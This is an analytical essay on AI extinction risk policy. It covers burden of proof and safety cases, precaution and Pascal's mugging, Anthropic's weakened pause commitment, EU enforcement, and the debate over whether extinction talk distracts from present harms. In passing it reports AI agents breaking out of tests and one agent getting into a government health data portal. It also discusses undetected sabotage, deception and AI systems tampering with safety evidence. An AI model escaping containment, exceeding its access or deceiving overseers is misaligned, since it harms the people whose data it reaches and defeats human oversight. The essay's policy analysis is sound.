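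A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is above the threshold attributed to Compton.

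The physicists knew from theory what to calculate. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligent agent would do, so they can't simply repeat the exercise. But the episode is still a precedent for checking first. It is also a less reassuring precedent, because the people who checked worked for the project to build the bomb, and they did it in secret.

### Putting the burden on developers

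In many dangerous industries, a company has to show that its product is safe enough before it can go ahead. Aircraft makers must show that any failure likely to bring down a plane is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a new medicine. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI should likewise have to show that they keep risks below an acceptable level.

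Axios illustrated the comparison by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The example fits Hubinger's warning quite well, since both concern future products. One difference is that nobody could opt out of the risk from a superintelligence the way people can refuse to board a plane.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) gives two main reasons for putting the burden on developers. The first is that present tests can easily miss problems, and governments may not be able to acquire the expertise to find them quickly enough. The second is that developers know their own systems best. Druzin and colleagues find a similar argument in Judge Weeramantry's dissent in an International Court of Justice case about French nuclear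 tests. He wrote that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it.

Bengio and colleagues want developers to write safety cases, as makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software do. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer identifies what could go wrong, explains what will prevent it, and makes claims that somebody could show to be false.

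An agent that moves a company's booking system to a new database could lose bookings or leak customers' card numbers. Its developer might acknowledge both risks but argue that the agent is safe because it works on a copy without card numbers and has no internet connection. An outside tester can try to connect to the internet from inside the system, and if she succeeds, the safety case fails. If she doesn't, the worst likely result is a day of lost work. This safety case wouldn't cover an agent that works on the live database, because it depends on using a copy.

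It is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much. Bengio and colleagues therefore think that people who disagree about the future of AI could still agree on safety cases. If sceptics are right that agents will remain too limited to threaten anyone's survival, developers should be able to show this easily. Proving safety becomes hard only if the systems become as powerful as the people who fear them expect.

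Developers have an interest in concluding that their own products are safe, so Bengio and colleagues don't want them to make that judgment themselves. Under this proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk, pay experts to examine the safety cases, and hold developers liable if their claims turned out to be false.

A more drastic proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, came out on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development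 (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

Signatories disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Who is right depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions. If researchers learned how to control superintelligence within five years, the rule would have worked like the one for new drugs. If they never learned, or if a stubborn minority prevented a consensus, it would be a permanent ban. The demand for public support could also block a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

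### Delay costs lives too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle for forbidding everything, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a risky new heart drug protects some patients from side effects, but others may die of heart disease while they wait. If both choices could kill people, "avoid serious harm" doesn't tell the regulator which one to make. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, applies this to AI. As Druzin and colleagues report, he argues that the benefits of AI are certain and large, whereas people disagree about whether the existential risk is real, so regulation should wait until regulators know more.

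Druzin and colleagues respond with Sunstein's own work. Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for these risks, which calls for a large margin of safety and requires less evidence, though regulators should still choose the cheapest effective measures. Extinction by AI seems to be the sort of risk he means. McGinnis also can't assume that regulators will learn enough before it is too late to act.

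Extinction is also permanent, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like, though those who die during it are gone for good. This is a reason to prefer delay when the two look about equally harmful, but the harm from delay still counts.

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of how AI might kill everyone, opposes a shutdown even though his team couldn't rule out extinction. In Scientific American he argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that people do care about them. He would rather fund AI safety research, reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring. These measures would help whether or not AI causes the next disaster.

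Vermeer is right that caution has downsides. But someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still support a delay, as the person with a 5% estimate does in the example above. Vermeer calls the catastrophe "highly uncertain", which could describe a risk of one in ten or one in a million, and his conclusion is much easier to defend if the risk is one in a million. His argument also works better against stopping all AI than against the Statement on Superintelligence, whose backers want to keep developing AI tools for medicine and energy. They would give up only the benefits that require superintelligence, which might be enormous but are about as speculative as the danger.

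### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, there may be no probability too small to act on. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem in 2007 with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The story is called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger is telling the truth. If the stranger threatens a quadrillion people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, so paying him seems worthwhile. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can threaten more people to make up for it.

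Some arguments about extinction have the same weakness. Suppose ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and L includes them all. With the other numbers unchanged, delay would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above about one in 125 million. Almost any frightening story about a new technology could meet that standard. Such an argument might not favour delay, because delay could also lead to extinction, for instance if humanity needed advanced AI to survive an engineered plague. If one person put the risk of extinction from going ahead at one in 100 million and another put the risk from delay at one in 50 million, they would favour opposite policies, and neither could give a good reason for the difference.

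The argument for precaution doesn't have to take this form. If we count only living people, the threshold in the original example is 1%, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely events. A median estimate of 5% may be wrong, but it isn't tiny. Still, the arithmetic doesn't support everyone who wants a delay. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, a delay that cuts it by 10% saves 800 lives on average but leads to 8 million deaths. Anyone who thinks a one in a million chance would still justify stopping has to count future generations, which also brings in the stranger's argument.

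### Nobody can prove a negative

Another objection is that developers could never prove that an AI will not do something terrible. In one sense this is true, but no one can prove that a plane will never crash either, and regulators ask only for good evidence that crashes will be rare enough.

For the most dangerous systems, even that much proof may be impossible to get. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 attempts. To be equally confident that it misbehaves less than once in a million attempts, we would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations that matter, but nobody can safely give an agent a real chance to take over. Bengio and colleagues say that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that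 it lacks one.

Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem with biology. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because passing the tests doesn't show that a model would be much use to a terrorist in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

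The burden of proof matters most when the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, because clear evidence leads to the same decision whoever bears the burden. If critics have to prove danger, developers may release the model, but if developers have to prove safety, they must wait or add protections, as Anthropic says it did.

Developers could rely less on tests by giving reasons why a system couldn't do much damage even if it tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how this argument might change as agents improve. At first, a developer might only have to show that its models aren't capable of undetected sabotage. Later it would also need to limit what the models can access, monitor them, and provide evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the safety research, the developer would have to consider that they may have tampered with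 the evidence.

If nobody can yet make such an argument for a superintelligent agent, requiring one from its developers amounts to a ban for now. Opponents can object to the ban, but the inability to prove the agent safe is a poor reason to allow its development. A better objection is that the danger is too unlikely to justify the requirement.

### Preparing for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor, two critics of extinction estimates, would put less effort into preventing powerful AI and more into helping society cope with it. They first set out this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarizes their view as being that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example,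 if a government let only two companies train large models, supervising them would be easier, but an attacker who found a flaw in either company's model could exploit it almost everywhere.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the possibility that AI may automate AI research, but they expect human institutions to set the pace of change. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They criticize those in the AI safety debate who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe, though they accept that slowing can buy valuable time. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend on every developer being careful.

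Resilience can be well worth its cost. Suppose that better pandemic monitoring, backup systems for power stations and stores of food would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, but cost the equivalent of 80,000 lives. By the formula above, they would be worth having if the chance of extinction were above 0.1%, compared with 1% for the delay in the original example, so even the forecasters who put the risk at 0.38% should want them. They would also help in an ordinary pandemic or a war.

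Resilience is less useful the closer a disaster comes to killing everyone. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but a society can't recover from extinction. Stored food and isolated communities might save the last few thousand people, but only if nobody is hunting them. If a superintelligent agent took control permanently, survivors with plenty of food would still be disempowered. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably reply that this argument assumes a sudden, all-powerful superintelligence, which they don't expect. Their preference for resilience over delay therefore depends partly on that forecast, and anyone who doubts the forecast has reason to want both resilience and delay.

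### Who has the burden in December 2026?

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must identify the dangers those models create and take steps to reduce them. Unlike drug companies, they can release a new product without a regulator's approval. But the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

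The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

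The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can do anything about the break-ins. But the Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the exemption applies when it is least appropriate, because an agent that can escape from a test can do harm before anyone has decided to sell it.

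International law doesn't clearly put the burden of proof on developers either. Druzin and colleagues think it should, and point to treaties that let states dump certain waste at sea only after studies showed it to be harmless. But they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

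The main laws in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic notes in its account of the new policy. Developers must explain how they handle these risks, but they don't have to show that the risks are acceptably low. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal ban on superintelligence.

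Much therefore depends on what companies promise voluntarily. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company accepted a burden of proof by committing to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, a commitment described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

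On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. One executive said that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its new policy, Anthropic still says that developers should make a strong argument for the safety of their most capable models, and that third parties should ideally judge that argument. But it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if others don't. It does promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

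Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would hardly reduce the risk and might increase it, since the least careful developers would then set the pace. This could well be true, but every other leading company can say the same, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer that everybody did. Anthropic partly answers this with commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing likewise. Those would help only if companies could check on one another or a government did it for them.

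In November, more than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and criticizes it for racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and its newsletter reports that the statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised over $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend because the company announced the change and published its reasons the same day.

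Pinker, who finds most of the doom scenarios preposterous, and Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, both signed the statement. They almost certainly disagreed about how dangerous Anthropic's work is. But people can disagree about the size of the risk and still think that a company that considers its own technology this dangerous should have to show that it is safe before going ahead.

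## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that attention to extinction from AI reduces attention to present harms, or action on them. For example, a legislator who spends the afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Many critics of extinction warnings think that such choices add up and leave people whom AI already harms worse off.

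Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave examples of those harms in Scientific American in 2023, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. That June, the editors of *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. The editors argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also complained that a small group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

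Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that a focus on existential threats takes attention away from what matters now. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, thinks this focus benefits AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says their leaders advertise superintelligence instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

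The most careful version is in the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time and funders have to choose. People also copy each other's concerns, so a whole society can end up looking in one direction. They don't want research on extinction to stop. They object to making it a global priority like pandemics or nuclear war, and compare it to an asteroid strike, which could certainly happen but gets little money because other problems are more pressing. (One of the four authors is a vice president at Google.)

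Coxon's resignation revived the argument in September 2026. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's view that existential warnings can create a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball, a science writer, adds that such warnings misplace responsibility. News reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" made it easy to overlook the people who had left them a route to the internet.

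In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) argues that the distraction also occurs inside AI companies, because people who expect a superintelligence to get past any barrier will work on its goals and neglect the barriers. He cites an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. The government said it had no evidence that anyone's health records had been accessed.

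These critics make three different claims. Talk of extinction might use up limited public concern, research money or legislators' time. It might let AI companies decide what everybody discusses. Or it might attract investors by making AI look more powerful than it is. The claims need different evidence, since a survey that shows whether people who read about extinction worry less about fraud can't show why a fund bought shares in Anthropic.

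### Looking for a cause

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects, and the second is that if it has them, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

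| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. | Not necessarily. Money could go to both problems. |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too. | Probably not. Executives already had money and power. | It could. |
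| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence. | Companies seem to prefer other strategies. | To some extent, if they play down present harms. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. | The evidence points the other way. | In principle. |

They note that tobacco and energy companies influenced policy by playing down the dangers of their products, which makes it odd to explain the influence of AI executives by their talk of extinction. Their other example is less persuasive. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that it cared about an embarrassing present harm, but a company can do that and still prefer to talk about the distant future.

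Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm. One of his objections was that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum. Worry about one danger of AI can make people look for others. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might put effort into cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

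Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence and so has an interest in that conclusion. But readers can check the reasoning, and most of it holds up. Its main limitation is that few people had looked for evidence of distraction at the time, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to doubt that it occurs. The critics who confidently asserted the distraction had mostly not tried to measure it.

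### Five headlines

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

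The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

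Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

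One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Taken alone, that result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three or four of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level even if all the effects were really zero. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed that level. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures suggest that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that experiment.

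Reading five headlines about extinction doesn't noticeably reduce people's concern about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

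But participants read five headlines once, which is very different from living through a month in which extinction leads the news. They could also rate both fraud and extinction ten out of ten, whereas editors and foundations have to divide limited space and money between them. And the participants were members of the public, while Richards and colleagues were mostly worried about lawmakers, regulators and researchers. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but don't show how it affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

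### Laws, money and news

At the end of 2023, after a year of prominent warnings, Erich Grunewald looked outside experiments for signs that talk of extinction was distracting from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his findings. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who campaign on present harms.

Grunewald found that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for campaigners and organizations that work on present harms had mostly held steady or grown, and several of the campaigners had gained Twitter followers faster than before. He also estimated that a rise in searches for existential risk somewhat reduced interest in copyright but increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by about as much. He admitted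 that this estimate used a simplified model and was weak evidence.

Campaigners against present harms were still raising money, too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under the foundation's 2021 grant. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have appeared yet.

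The UK's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risks were about subjects connected with extinction, and the fourth covered all the threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already handling those threats. Not all British legislators were preoccupied with extinction, however. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report that called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them get in the way of addressing more immediate problems.

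Biden's order is no longer good evidence, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But legislators have since addressed both kinds of risk. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. That autumn Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, and two weeks later a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

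Europe is a harder case because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, while the rules for the most powerful models stayed in force. The Commission's stated reasons were late technical standards and the burden on companies, though a critic could say that the proposal delayed protection against real dangers while keeping protection against speculative ones. The online essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the slimmed-down European Act with a stalled bill in London and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that the public has been the side that failed to organize. If industry lobbying delayed these rules, extinction talk isn't needed to explain the delay.

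Funders also continue to support work on present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects jobs, democracy, education and the arts. Gary Marcus estimates that the people he calls doomers have raised close to $1 billion, perhaps more. Nobody can tell from these totals how much the foundations would have given if no one had mentioned extinction.

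The share of AI news stories about present harms can also fall while their number rises. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, 90 of them on present harms. After a viral warning it runs 200, with 120 on present harms and 80 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number has risen by a third. The extra AI stories have displaced other coverage, though it may have been on unrelated subjects such as sport or the weather.

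Public opinion after Coxon's post looks more like growing concern about AI overall than like concern about extinction replacing concern about present harms. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports Blue Rose Research's finding that AI had grown in importance to voters more in one week than in the previous year. Even after three weeks of heavy coverage of extinction, Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's results, but without a matching poll from August, we can't tell whether concern about present harms fell.

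### The weakest of six themes

Extinction warnings may be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

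Messages about jobs did best, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike any they have experienced. They also report that hardly anyone searched Google for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

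They have no obvious reason to want this result, since they count extinction among the dangers of AI and say early warnings moved them to act. But the method only ranks the six themes, so one had to come last even if all were persuasive. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject. A single line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real considerably lowered the average for mental health. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's post.

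Extinction can be a weak message without being a distraction. If the public ignores talk of extinction, that talk can't be using up much of the public's concern, just as a charity poster that everybody walks past doesn't stop anyone from giving to another charity. But it could distract the campaigners who pay for it. If they want rules for AI companies and jobs are the better argument, the money they spend on extinction messages would be more effective if spent on messages about jobs.

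### Are the warnings marketing?

Marcus believes the net effect of a decade of talk about doom has been to make OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors richer and more powerful. Each time someone shouts that AI will kill everybody, he writes, venture capitalists "toss in billions more." Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

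In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander calls three versions of this charge "clearly false": that companies use talk of extinction to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He points out that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, and most of them worked at universities. Hinton left Google to speak freely. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, does have a commercial interest, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

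Alexander also shows that some executives held these fears before they had anything to gain. In 2013, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. Alexander also thinks that spreading these fears as a plot would be very stupid. A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites politicians to ban it, as Senator Sanders has proposed.

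Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested (became his to keep), so he gains nothing if his warning raises the company's value. Ball thinks the warnings do harm but believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the fear is fake, but it doesn't answer Marcus, who accepts that many people at these companies believe the warnings and whose claim is about what the warnings do. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the same distinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio thinks a warning can be honest and still work as an advertisement, since customers may assume that a technology able to end civilization can also handle tasks like email.

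Alexander's history even supports Marcus's case. If Amodei feared superintelligence years before starting Anthropic, that fear may be part of why he started it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. So extinction talk probably helped create some of the leading AI companies, and Swoboda and colleagues' finding of no evidence that it increases investment is too strong for those early years. But it may not have made much difference, because Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and somebody would very likely have built chatbots with it anyway.

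There is less reason to think that warnings bring in money today. Investment and alarm both rise when models improve, so they would rise together even if neither affected the other. Coxon's warning evidently didn't scare investors away from Anthropic's public offering two months later, but investors also had the company's products and sales to consider.

Two versions of the charge that warnings serve to capture regulation are hard to reconcile. Gebru thinks companies use talk of superintelligence to escape outside rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks such talk helps established companies obtain rules that keep rivals out. It compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists in an old story, who supported Sunday bans on selling alcohol on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Both charges could be true if a company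 wanted strict rules for newcomers and lenient ones for itself, but the record so far is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have applied mostly to large developers like itself.

Parts of the industry are also paying to discredit the warnings. Tyler Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets with the help of AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling them a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that the most active accounts included industry-linked political groups, the White House and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups.

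It would be strange for AI investors to fund a campaign against extinction talk if that talk were good advertising for AI in general. But they could still believe that it benefits OpenAI and Anthropic at the expense of the smaller companies they invest in, which is R Street's theory. Johnston chose the search terms and accounts, so the analysis can't show how much of the overall criticism comes from industry. Some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry, and we can't tell from either side's funding whether its arguments are correct.

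A milder complaint has better evidence, that the industry has too much influence over who counts as an expert. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. Building language models gives people knowledge of how the models behave, but no special knowledge of pandemics, war or what governments will do, and most of the steps from a dangerous agent to extinction depend on those.

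### If it were a distraction

Suppose a town council spends so long discussing a cracked dam that nobody mends the street lights. Residents who trip in the dark have a fair complaint, but their bruises don't tell the council whether the dam will hold. In the same way, proof that extinction talk had cost victims of facial recognition a new law would be a reason to talk about it differently, or less. It wouldn't lower the probability of extinction at all. (Nor does Hoes and Gilardi's result raise it.)

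The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms needs a premise about how likely extinction is, because attention to a likely enough disaster is well spent. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and give reasons, including that AI depends on people for power and chips. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate could agree with everything they say about limited time and money and still conclude that present harms are the distraction.

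The charge that the warnings are marketing is more relevant to whether they are true, because much of the case for a high probability of catastrophe consists of experts reporting their own opinions. Those opinions deserve less trust if the experts profit from giving them. But an argument that others can check, such as Carlsmith's six premises, is equally strong or weak whoever makes it.

### Where the two concerns compete

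Many measures would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Korman wants AI companies to have better security, and anyone who fears that agents will escape human control should want that too, even if they doubt it would contain a superintelligence. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach 12 weeks after it happened. A duty to look for such incidents and report them quickly would protect patients' records now and give earlier warning of agents that are getting harder to control. Richards and colleagues themselves favour research on detecting manipulation by AI, and would keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

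Reducing present harms could also make extinction less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse without becoming superintelligent. If false videos have led people to distrust every official announcement, for instance, a government will find it harder to contain an engineered virus. In 2023 Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral students in AI, made a similar case for working on present problems in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *TIME*.

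Other measures address only present harms or only the risk of extinction. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave every harm on Hanna and Bender's list as it is, because police forces and landlords already have the software they need. A ban on facial recognition in policing would not slow down an AI company's research. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power cover the few models that might one day threaten everybody but miss a small program that rejects job applicants because of their age. For measures like these, legislators do have to find time for separate bills.

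Efforts to prevent extinction sometimes conflict directly with efforts to reduce present harms. Once a company lets anyone download a powerful model, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous, so people who fear extinction often want to restrict such releases. But Richards and colleagues warn that restrictions could make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model for bias without the developer's permission, and a small firm can use one without paying OpenAI or Google. A government could reduce the conflict by restricting only the most capable models and requiring their developers to let independent researchers examine them, though small firms would still have to pay to use those models.
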